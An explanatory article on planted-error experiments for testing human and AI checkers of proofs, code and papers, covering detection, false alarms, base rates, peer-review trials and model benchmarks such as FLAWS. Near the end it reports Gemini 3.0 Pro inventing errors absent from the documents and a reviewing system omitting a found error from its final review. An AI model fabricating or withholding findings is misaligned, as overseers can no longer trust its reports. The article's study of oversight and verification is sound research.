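# Detecting subtle planted errors in long proofs, code and arguments

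## What a planted-error experiment measures

A planted-error experiment tests how well a checker finds mistakes. The experimenter takes a text that seems sound, such as a mathematical proof, a computer program, a research paper or an argument, adds an error to it, called a planted error, and gives the result to a person or a machine to check. The experimenter therefore knows where the error is and what is wrong before the checking starts. A natural error is one that a human or a language model made without being asked to. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text.

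A planted-error experiment measures the share of planted errors that a referee misses. If an experimenter plants ten errors and the referee finds six, the referee missed 40% of them. Natural errors are the ones that matter in practice, but if a referee reports two in a paper, nobody knows whether it contained two or seven, so nobody can calculate the share missed.

Planting errors to see how many people find is older than language models. Gerald Weinberg proposed it for programmers around 1970, borrowing from radar stations where the system showed operators artificial aircraft and recorded how many they noticed. Harlan Mills of IBM then used it to estimate how many faults remained in a program. Suppose testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs and also find 30 natural bugs, meaning ones nobody planted. If they also found three quarters of the natural bugs, the program began with about 40 of them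 and about ten remain. The estimate is wrong to the extent that planted bugs are easier or harder to find than natural ones.

One could instead collect texts whose errors are already known. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), who built *FLAWS*, a set of research papers with inserted errors, explain why they didn't take this approach. Authors who withdraw a paper usually leave a note, but the note often doesn't identify the exact error, and the paper may well contain others. Experts can check such papers by hand, but this is slow and expensive. One earlier team ended up with 91 annotated errors in 83 papers.

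### One changed word

A theorem from first-year analysis shows what an experiment of this kind can ask of a checker. A continuous function on a closed bounded interval is bounded. "Closed" means that the interval includes its endpoints, and a bounded function is one whose values never exceed some fixed size. The proof, as in the course notes *The boundedness theorem* (2001), goes roughly like this:

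1. Suppose f is continuous on the closed interval [a, b] but unbounded. Then for every whole number n there is a point xₙ in the interval where |f(xₙ)| is greater than n.
2. All these points lie between a and b, so by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem some subsequence of them converges to a limit α.
3. The interval is closed, so α belongs to it.
4. Since f is continuous at α, its values along the subsequence converge to f(α), which is a finite number. By step 1 those same values grow without limit. This is a contradiction, so f is bounded.

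Changing "closed" to "open" in the theorem makes it false, because an open interval leaves out its endpoints. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) made this swap, among other one-line edits to existing proofs, in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*. The standard counterexample, given in ProofWiki's *Continuous Real-Valued Function is not necessarily Bounded*, is f(x) = 1/x on the open interval (0, 1), which is continuous at every point of the interval but grows without bound as x approaches 0.

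In the counterexample, if xₙ = 1/(n+1), then f(xₙ) = n+1, which is greater than n, as step 1 requires. These points converge to 0, which is not in the interval, so step 3 fails. Step 4 then relies on f(0), which is undefined. MathReference's *Limits and Continuity, Continuous Function Attains its Maximum* explains more generally that the limit may lie on the boundary, which an open set does not contain.

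Detection means judging that the altered text contains an error. It is weak evidence of understanding, because a checker who wrongly distrusts the valid appeal to Bolzano–Weierstrass reaches the same verdict, and a coin flip would give it half the time. Localisation is harder because the checker must point to the actual error or explain it, here by observing that the limit can fall on a missing endpoint. Repair means correcting the text, here by restoring "closed" or by keeping the open interval and assuming more about the function (uniform continuity is enough). Because more than one repair can be correct, an experimenter cannot grade a repair simply by comparing it with the original text.

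Even scoring localisation requires deciding which location counts as correct. The edited word is in the theorem statement, but the first inference to fail is step 3. If only the edited line were accepted, a reader who named step 3 and gave 1/x as proof that it fails would lose marks, which seems perverse.

In practice, too, models can be similar at detection but differ at localisation. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) scored the two separately on several collections of worked solutions, one of which included flawed answers that experts had written to graduate-level science questions. On that collection, OpenAI's GPT-4o was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at judging whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the flaw. A score based on verdicts alone would have hidden this gap. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

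How far a checker has to look depends on how the author wrote the proof. In the four steps above, step 3 cites the hypothesis that the interval is closed, so changing "closed" to "open" in the hypothesis makes the step contradict it. This is a local error, visible from one step and the earlier material that the step cites. *Lecture 16* (2024), a university handout, proves the same theorem without using the word "closed". It notes that the limit x₀ satisfies a ≤ x₀ ≤ b because every point of the subsequence does, and then uses continuity at x₀. If the interval is open, the line about x₀ is still true, but f may be undefined at a or b. To notice this, a reader has to remember the domain of f from the theorem statement until the end of the proof. If a terse author left out the line about x₀, the proof would never address whether the limit lies in the interval, and the reader would have to notice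 the gap. An error is global when it is visible only from several distant parts of a text together, or from what is absent, such as a missing case.

The handout also contains a natural error. The theorem concerns the interval [a, b], but the proof draws its sequence from [0, 1]. The slip is harmless and easy to fix, but in an experiment, a checker who reported it and missed the planted "open" would score nothing despite finding a real mistake. Xi and colleagues used papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference partly to make such cases rarer, though peer review does not eliminate them.

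An error's subtlety is how hard it is to find, which depends on who is checking and how much effort they spend. Calling an error subtle without stating who checked and for how long is therefore not very informative. A working analyst spots the open interval at once, having learned to look for the word "open", while a student may read past it. A language model that met the theorem many times in training might flag the unfamiliar wording without following the proof, in which case the experiment has measured memory.

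### Misses and false alarms

A verifier is a person, model or program that judges whether a text or a step is correct. Some experiments use a critic, a model that writes out suspected problems, usually to help a human judge. Both can make two kinds of error: a miss, which is accepting a flawed text or step as correct, and a false alarm, which is reporting a correct one as flawed. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous here because researchers use them for opposite events. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a false positive is a bad solution that a verifier passes. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, it is an objection to something that was right.

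A verifier that rejects everything catches the open interval and every other planted error, so its miss rate is zero. It also rejects the original theorem and every other theorem, so its verdicts carry no information. An experiment that uses only flawed texts would give this verifier a perfect score, so a sound design also includes unaltered texts.

Some verifiers in real tests reject everything they check. Yin and colleagues asked 19 language models to write small checking programs for tasks that AI agents carry out, then ran the programs on hidden sets of valid and invalid solutions. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions and accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. In the records that the researchers examined more closely, roughly 90% or more of the false alarms, where a program rejected a valid solution, came from programs that rejected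 every case for their task. One such program, written for a banking task, rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless lookup.

Balanced accuracy guards against this. It is the average of the share of correct texts accepted and the share of flawed texts rejected:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (correct texts accepted + flawed texts rejected)

A checker that rejects everything has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%. Accepting everything also gives 50%, as does tossing a coin, on average. The best model in the main comparison by Yin and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones, for a balanced accuracy of 81%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a more lopsided case, in which a mathematical scoring model missed only 2.0% of the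 planted errors in its test set but rejected 39.2% of the correct responses. That works out to a balanced accuracy of about 79%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead badly when most texts are correct. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points out that if a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a rater who accepts every answer without reading it is right 90% of the time.

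Balanced accuracy leaves out something that anyone who has to act on the verdicts will care about, namely how often a reported flaw is real. This depends on the base rate, the share of texts that are flawed to begin with. Take 1,000 proofs of which 100 are flawed, and a verifier that catches 80% of flawed proofs and raises false alarms on 10% of correct ones. It flags 80 of the flawed proofs and 90 of the 900 correct ones. That makes 170 flags, of which 80, or 47%, are right. Someone working through the flags would spend more than half the effort on proofs with nothing wrong in them. (The verifier's plain accuracy is 89%, so by that measure it loses to the rater who accepts everything.)

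In general, if p is the share of flawed texts, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is pd / (pd + (1 − p)a). With the same verifier and different base rates, 1,000 proofs give:

| Flawed proofs | Flaws caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Balanced accuracy is 85% in every row. The top row resembles many test sets, such as the graduate-level science collection of Recchia and colleagues, which has 191 correct solutions and 191 flawed ones. A verifier that looks dependable on such a set could overwhelm its users with false alarms where errors are rare.

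### The cost question

A checker with enough skill and time can always redo the work, so the useful question is how much less effort checking takes than redoing. Many people have the intuition that checking is easier than solving. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check.

The altered theorem partly fits the intuition, because once somebody proposes 1/x, a single line confirms that the theorem is false. But somebody has to think of 1/x first, and there is no comparable shortcut for confirming a correct theorem. A checker who looks for a counterexample and finds none has shown only that the search failed. *Theorist Toolbox* likewise says that its AI verifier's failure to break a claim does not certify the claim. In theory, checking takes little work under certain conditions, but an ordinary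 written proof need not meet them.

The checking cost ratio puts the matter in a form that one can measure:

checking cost ratio = cost of checking a text to a stated detection rate and false-alarm rate ÷ cost of producing the work afresh

An experiment has to report both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, because a checker who rejects everything catches every error with no effort. In an invented example, a mathematician needs 20 hours to prove a result. Checking someone else's proof for two hours catches 80% of planted errors with 10% false alarms, so the ratio of checking time to proving time is 0.1. Catching 95% with no more false alarms takes 12 hours, which raises the ratio to 0.6. It is an open question whether the ratio climbs towards 1 as texts get longer and errors more subtle.

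The ratio of the work of checking an answer to the work of producing a correct one can exceed 1. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, ran a system in which language models rewrite an answer as small steps and judge each one. On science questions, it generated 8.47 times as much text per problem as a single attempt at solving. That figure somewhat overstates the ratio, because a single attempt in their strongest setup was right only 56.3% of the time, so producing a correct answer would often take more than one attempt.

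The ratio matters for how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. For proofs and programs, the scorer is often a verifier. If it misses the open interval, it rewards the model for a false theorem. Yin and colleagues warn that a faulty verifier can do this repeatedly, and can also discard valid solutions. Only 20 of the 830 proofs accepted in the base-rate example are flawed, but rewarding those 20 pushes the model towards producing more of the flaws that this verifier misses. For this reason, *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests the models that assign such rewards on proofs with planted errors, some of which are minimal changes at a single point.

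Recchia and colleagues note that human experts, too, often have difficulty verifying what AI systems produce, and that researchers need solutions with known errors to test whether an oversight method leads a judge to the real flaw. A supervisor's approval is weak evidence that work is correct if the supervisor would have missed an error in it. And if a careful check takes as much effort as the work itself, supervisors can vouch only for as much work as they could have done themselves.

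## Experiments with human readers

Medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts to test how well peer review works. In peer review, an editor sends a submitted paper to a few researchers, who comment on it and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. Researchers have run similar experiments on code review, in which one software developer reads another's changes to a program.

### Peer reviewers

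In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper already accepted for publication and sent it to 420 reviewers for a general medical journal. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

The trial mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a difference, and group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1. One group received the paper in the journal's usual way and didn't know they were in a study, while the others knew. Godlee and her colleagues found no significant difference between this group and the others, which makes it less likely that reviewers scored badly because they weren't taking an artificial exercise seriously.

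Hiding the authors' names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer recommended rejection, although the margin of error only just excludes no effect. Reviewers who didn't see the names found about as many weaknesses as the others, so the verdict seems to depend on more than the errors a reviewer has noticed.

Around the same time, researchers sent a manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors to 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. These reviewers also missed most of the major errors.

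A larger trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) tested whether training helps. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues recruited 609 of the journal's reviewers and sent them up to three papers over several months. Each paper was a published report of a randomised trial, which assigns people to treatments by chance. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, were unpaid and had three weeks for each review.

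Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, later examined which errors the reviewers had found. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% each time. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical article about peer review and predatory publishing. The slight rise in errors found may partly be due to weaker reviewers dropping out. Those who left after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

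The error that reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance influenced who received which treatment. This is one of the most serious flaws a randomised trial can have. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were particularly unreliable at finding errors about the study's context, which presumably take some knowledge that the paper doesn't supply.

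Between the first and second papers, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop on appraising randomised trials, and another received a package covering similar material to study at home. A control group received no training. The results were as follows:

| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 (of 9) | Major errors found in paper 3 (of 9) | Recommended rejecting paper 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
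| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

In the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more major error than untrained reviewers but still missed about six. By the third paper, about six months later, the gap had narrowed to between half and two thirds of an error. It was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance and the number of comparisons.

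Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a systematic review, is slightly more favourable to training. It reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained ones 2.7, with the true difference probably between 0.20 and 0.90. This is unlikely to be independent evidence, because it comes from a single trial whose number of reviewers (418) and error counts match those in the third BMJ paper. Whether the benefit lasted therefore seems to depend on how one analyses the same data, and either way it is about half an error.

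The trial cannot show how many false alarms reviewers raised, because Schroter and colleagues counted the planted errors they reported but not the sound passages they criticised. Every paper was also flawed enough to deserve rejection, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have been right all three times. Training made reviewers more inclined to reject, but without a sound paper for comparison, it's hard to say how much of this was better judgment rather than harshness. The extra error they found suggests that they did learn something, but a reviewer who criticises more things will also find more of the planted errors.

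### Code reviewers

Experiments on code are easier to interpret in one respect, because the text is short and there are only one or two planted errors to find. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of code for managing employee holidays. Most worked in software, and 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience. The task didn't mention security, but the code contained a vulnerability. In each case the program accepted input from users without checking it, which an attacker could exploit.

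The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of the code. The first puts whatever a user enters as an employee number straight into a database query, so an attacker can enter query code that changes what the query does. This is SQL injection, one of the best-known attacks in computing. The second accepts a whole number without checking its range, so a user can gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative one.

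Of the 80 people who reviewed the first version, 52 (65%) found the injection. Of the 66 who reviewed the second, 14 (21%) found the unchecked number. Braz and colleagues describe developers as seven times more likely to detect the injection, but seven is the ratio of the odds (52 found to 28 missed, against 14 found to 52 missed). The detection rate was about three times as high for the injection.

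Both flaws have the same cause and the same kind of remedy, so the difference has to do with how they look to a reader. Participants who found the injection often said it was common and easy to notice, and one wrote that any SQL statement makes them consider injection. A missing range check has no comparable cue, so the reader has to ask what happens if the number is negative, much as a reader of the altered boundedness theorem has to ask whether the limit might fall on a missing endpoint.

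After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 80 who had missed it, 20 now found it (13 of 28 for the injection and 7 of 52 for the unchecked number). The remaining 60, or 41% of all participants, missed the flaw in the 140 lines of code both times.

The warning came with a second reading, and some of the 20 might have found the flaw on that reading without being warned. The experiment had no group that read the code again without a warning, so its results don't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of rereading.

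In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) removed this ambiguity by having each participant do only one review and varying the instructions between participants. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering website users, in which the researchers had planted two vulnerabilities. When a database operation failed, the program wrote sensitive information about the user to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now break. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both vulnerabilities.

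One group received no instruction about security. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security problems. Two more groups received the same instruction and a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, and the other had only seven, all relevant to the code. Both included items that pointed to the planted vulnerabilities.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log leak | Found the use of MD5 |
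|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Simply asking readers to look for security problems raised detection of the log leak from 3% to 46%, and of MD5 from 21% to 61%. I would put little weight on the exact size of the first increase, since the 3% represents one person.

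The only person in the uninstructed group who noticed the leak worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this kind of logging.

The checklists produced no significant improvement. With about 40 people in each group, a gain of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. But one might have expected a larger gain from a list of seven items, some of which pointed to the flaws.

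Like the BMJ trial, these experiments are limited because every participant reviewed flawed code. Developers who know to look for security problems may also report more harmless code as dangerous.

In an earlier experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for vulnerabilities. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types, and none of the developers found all seven.

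### Why readers miss errors

Reviewers may notice more than they report. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, described sending 300 reviewers a paper with eight inserted errors and said that none of them spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had been one of those reviewers, unaware of the experiment, and had stopped after listing three fatal flaws. She offered to look more closely if the editors wished, but they never asked. Even if all three flaws were planted, she would have scored three out of eight.

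Greenhalgh's letter is a single anecdote, but it identifies a real problem with counting the errors that reviewers report, because an editor may need only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. She also objects that the BMJ treated reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors, when much of it is interpretation and judgement.

Stopping early can't be the whole explanation. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop, yet Schroter and colleagues found in their 2008 analysis that these reviewers reported fewer errors than those who recommended it. More than 60% of them failed to mention the biased randomisation.

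The 2021 code experiment also bears on this question. Besides the vulnerability, an unchecked number, Braz and colleagues had planted an ordinary bug, a mishandled unusual case, to check that participants were making an effort. About half of the participants found the bug. Eight people who missed the vulnerability said they had mistaken the bug for it, so for them, finding one error did interfere with finding the other. Across all participants, however, there was no significant relationship between finding the bug and finding the vulnerability in the first review. A cleaner test would plant one error in some texts and several in others, or tell readers how many there are.

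The reviewers at the BMJ had three weeks but used only a small part of that time, which suggests that a later deadline alone would have changed little. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that the trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a review and the untrained ones 109. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones, and they found slightly more errors in it. This doesn't show that time is irrelevant, because the papers differed and the weaker reviewers had tended to drop out.

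Time may matter more for some errors than for others. In the 2022 code experiment, people who took longer over the review were more likely to find the log leak, but the relationship was not significant for MD5. This is possibly because a reader who knows that MD5 is unsafe only needs to see the name, whereas finding the leak requires working out what the program writes to the log. But participants chose how long to spend, and those who took longer may have been more careful in other ways. An experiment would have to assign review times at random to measure the effect of extra time.

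Missing knowledge explains some misses. Ten of the uninstructed reviewers who overlooked MD5 said they lacked the knowledge or experience to recognise the problem, as did seven of those with security instructions. A reviewer who doesn't know that attackers can break MD5 won't learn it by reading the code more carefully. The checklists should have helped such people, so it's somewhat puzzling that they made so little difference. Perhaps a reader who doesn't understand why an item is on the list has trouble matching it to the code.

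The evidence from peer review is mixed on whether reviewers with more training or experience do better. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews, but *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, cites a study in which no type of formal training or experience predicted a reviewer's performance. Both findings concern the general quality of reviews rather than the share of planted errors found.

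What readers are looking for seems to matter a great deal, and the evidence for this is better. The 2022 experiment gave the security instruction to randomly chosen reviewers. Everyone reviewed the same code, and the instruction didn't explain what MD5 was or how logs leak information, so it must have worked mostly by prompting people to use knowledge they already had. Participants' accounts are consistent with this. Nine of the uninstructed reviewers who missed the log leak said they had been concentrating on things other than security, and one wrote that they had focused on structure and readability. Others assumed that somebody else would check, and one expected a separate security assessment.

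Xi and colleagues cite research in which reviewers assessed each criterion less well when they had to evaluate several together. In an ordinary review, the reader has to consider originality, clarity and importance as well as correctness. A reader who checks only for errors may find more of them, but will need separate time to assess the rest.

Readers may also check less carefully when a text seems plausible or its conclusion appeals to them. In one experiment, researchers wrote two versions of a fabricated manuscript with identical methods sections. One version reported that a treatment worked, and the other reported no effect. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no effect and rated the methods of the positive version higher. Neither a lack of knowledge nor the difficulty of the text can explain this, because both were the same for the two versions. However, reviewers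 may have seen the errors in the positive version and been more willing to forgive them.

Something similar may have happened in the BMJ trial. Some reviewers discovered through literature searches that the test papers came from published articles. A few of them concluded that the papers must be good, while others guessed that somebody had corrupted them and looked harder for errors.

### Length, subtlety and the number of readers

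None of the BMJ or code-review experiments described here assigned people to texts of different lengths or gave them different amounts of time, so they can't show how the effort of checking grows with length. They do show that subtlety matters even when length hardly changes. The two code experiments used between 137 and 160 lines, and among reviewers given no security instructions, detection ranged from 65% for the SQL injection to 3% for the log leak. The participants and programs differed between the experiments, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

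If one reader misses most of the errors, an editor can ask more readers. Suppose that each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding any given major error, about the average in the BMJ trial, and that reviewers succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is then

1 − 0.7ⁿ

This comes to 51% with two reviewers and 96% with nine. Nine reviews take a little over 16 hours, at about 109 minutes each.

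The calculation is optimistic because some errors are much harder to find than others. Suppose instead that reviewers have a 55% chance of finding half of the errors and a 5% chance of finding the rest. The average is still 30%, but nine reviewers would find almost all of the easy errors and only 37% of the hard ones. Finding 95% of the hard errors would take 59 reviewers and more than 100 hours. These percentages are invented, but the BMJ results suggest differences of this kind, since biased randomisation was much easier to find than the average error.

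Finding out how many natural errors a document contains can take many readers. In one study, 260 people, from medical students to professors, searched the tables and figures of a published trial report for pairs of statements that could not both be true. Together they found 39 different discrepancies.

Whether so much checking is worthwhile depends on how much effort it would take to redo the work. A clinical trial can occupy a large team for years, so even 100 hours of reviewing is a small fraction of the effort of repeating it, and the checking cost ratio stays low. A competent developer might write 160 lines of code in a day, so eight one-hour reviews of a program that long would take as much time as writing it again.

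## Tests of models on arguments, papers and code

Language models can read hundreds of papers in the time a human reviewer needs for a few, so researchers can test models on many more planted errors than people. For *FLAWS*, Xi and colleagues produced 713 altered papers, each with one planted error, and asked five models to find the errors. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, located 39.1% of the errors when it could name up to ten suspect passages per paper, and 19.2% when only its first three counted.

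These scores date from late 2025, and all five models now have successors. The errors tested were unusually hard to find, because the researchers discarded any that looked easy.

### Planting errors in research papers

Xi and colleagues started with 623 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted in 2025. They used GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to plant the errors. Each model read a paper, listed its main claims and, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages so that the paper no longer supported it. The researchers told the models to write mistakes that a paper's authors might realistically have made, and that a reader could find from the text alone but a master's student would not easily spot.

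In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro altered a paper about reviewers who collude to review each other's work at a conference. Reviewers bid for the papers they want, and software matches reviewers to papers by a score. A bid doubles the score in the original paper, but Gemini changed the formula so that a bid only adds 0.1. In one of the paper's datasets, an average pairing scores 0.26 without a bid, so a bid raises the score to 0.36 instead of 0.52. Such a weak bonus makes it hard to believe the paper's claim that colluders can get up to 30% of the papers they are after.

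The new formula looks reasonable on its own, so this is a global error. The reader has to compare the formula with results elsewhere in the paper, and even then can only suspect that 0.1 is too small. To confirm it, the reader would have to rerun the matching, which was part of the authors' work.

The researchers removed errors in several stages:

| Errors remaining | Written by GPT-5 | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
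|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9,154 | 4,025 |
| After removing invalid errors | 9,105 | 4,008 |
| After removing errors the model predicted would be easy | 1,722 | 3,373 |
| After removing edits that did not match the paper's source | 1,358 | 2,971 |
| After removing errors the same model could find | 632 | 1,560 |
| After removing papers that failed to compile as PDFs | 468 | 1,287 |
| After sampling one error per paper | 265 | 448 |

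To predict which errors would be easy to find, a new session of the model that had written each error read the change and an explanation of it, then estimated whether a model reviewing the paper would find the error at least about 20% of the time. GPT-5 judged 81% of its own errors too easy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 16%. This stage also changed the mix of errors, removing 96% of GPT-5's errors about how the authors had implemented a method but only 75% of its faulty assumptions. Faulty assumptions make up about half of the final 713 errors.

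Later, the researchers tested whether the model could find the errors it had planted. They gave the altered paper to another new session, told it that somebody had broken one of the paper's claims, and let it name up to ten passages. They discarded any planted error that it named.

### How far the filter lowers the scores

In this last test, GPT-5 located 30.9% of the surviving errors it had written, and Gemini 2.5 Pro located 23.4% of its own. A model that always gave the same answers would have scored zero on its own errors, but a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and the conditions had also changed. The models now read a PDF instead of the source file and didn't know that anyone had planted an error, but the scoring was more lenient.

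The published counts give a rough idea of how much the filter matters. GPT-5 found 53% of its own errors during the filtering, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 47%. Suppose GPT-5 had faced both the discarded and the surviving errors in the final test. If it had found every discarded error again, it would have scored

0.535 + 0.465 × 0.309 ≈ 68%

If the discarded errors were no easier than those kept, it would have scored the same 31%. The true figure is probably in between. The equivalent range for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 23% to 60%. Neither range accounts for the thousands of errors that the models had already rejected as too easy, which might have raised the scores further.

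One might expect the filter to penalise a model mainly on the errors that it wrote itself. The scores with ten guesses do not show this:

| Model | Errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro (448) | Errors by GPT-5 (265) | All errors (713) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 30.9% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% | 21.5% |
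| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% | 19.8% |

Every model, including GPT-5, did worse on the errors GPT-5 wrote than on those Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. GPT-5's score was 30% lower in relative terms, and the scores of the three models that wrote no errors were 26% to 38% lower. Gemini's better score on its own errors would be surprising if models were especially bad at finding errors they had written.

The simplest explanation is that errors one model misses tend to be hard for all of them. Alternatively, models may be unusually good at recognising their own errors, which would cancel out the penalty. Either way, the filter seems to have lowered every model's scores without changing the ranking much. GPT-5 still came first when Xi and colleagues ranked the models without counting each model's results on its own errors.

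### What counts as finding the error

Some of the planted errors may not be real errors. Xi and colleagues had human annotators examine 59 errors planted by each model, and the annotators judged 57 of GPT-5's (97%) and 53 of Gemini's (90%) to be valid. The rest only restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had. These invalid errors don't change the result much. If the same shares hold for the whole set and GPT-5 found none of the invalid errors, it located about 42% of the valid ones.

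The scoring is also generous because a model gets credit if any passage it quotes matches any passage that the error affects, including claims elsewhere that no longer hold. In the collusion example, these include the headline finding that colluders obtain up to 30% of the papers. A model that quoted this sentence for an unrelated reason would have received credit. Such matches may be uncommon, since the automated scorer agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases.

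The test included no unaltered papers, so it didn't measure a false-alarm rate. GPT-5 listed 8.5 passages per paper on average, so a human would have to read about 22 passages for each planted error it located. Across the five models, this number ranged from 19 to 25. Much of GPT-5's large lead with ten guesses therefore came from its longer lists, although it also led narrowly when only the first three guesses counted. The other passages weren't necessarily all false alarms, because some may contain errors that were already in the papers.

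Xi and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 115 errors in computer science papers from outside machine learning. GPT-5 located 46.3% with ten guesses and 17.9% with three. Its performance on the main set is therefore probably not specific to machine-learning papers, but all of these papers are in computer science.

### Newer tests on papers

Later models have done much better on a different set of papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because each system missed some errors that others caught.

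The rise from 39% to 71% can't be treated as a measure of progress over one or two years, because the field was different and each paper contained about ten errors instead of one. Litvak also did not measure false alarms. This is a particular problem for the pooled figure, because adding another system cannot reduce the number of planted errors caught, but it gives the reader more reports to check.

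In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. This makes sense because a checker can question an altered sentence, but has to know what the paper should contain to notice a deletion. Seven is a small sample, but the result suggests that a benchmark that only alters existing passages will overstate how well models detect errors.

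Models also find fewer errors when asked for a general review. Xi and colleagues note that in 2023 GPT-4 struggled to find errors planted in 13 papers when asked to review them, and did better when asked specifically for errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a larger experiment with two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B. The researchers planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine-learning conference. The models reported 12.1% of the errors under ordinary instructions and 22.2% after the researchers added a sentence telling them to verify the content.

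Human code reviewers improved much more when told to look for security problems, but that instruction narrows the search to one kind of flaw, while a model told to verify a paper still has to check everything.

These two models also seem to have read poorly in other ways. About half the reviews they wrote from the text alone described figures they had not received. When they received the figures, they found fewer errors and gave the papers higher scores. Newer models may behave differently, so I would not generalise from these results.

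*ProReviewer* (2026) reports similarly low scores for a newer open model. The test used 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. An error counted as found if the system mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses. Three reviewing systems built on Qwen3.5-397B found 15%, 19% and 21% of the errors. ProReviewer, which uses a model about one fiftieth of that size, found 27%. Its six-point lead over the best of the others is only about seven errors, so it might not hold up in a larger test.

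ProReviewer sometimes noted an error in its working log but left it out of the final review. These misses resemble Trisha Greenhalgh's account of reviewing for the BMJ.

False alarms can be just as serious. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3.0 Pro could find planted errors in papers on medicine and supply chains. Many of the errors were crude, such as corrupted spelling or an absurd, unrelated phrase. The researchers gave the model one document at a time, then a small batch, then a large batch. The model began to report errors that were in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster".

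These inventions imitate the style of the planted errors. A researcher who counted only the planted errors the model found would miss them. But a simple program can catch them by checking whether each quoted phrase appears in the document. A false alarm about the logic of a real passage takes much more work to dismiss.

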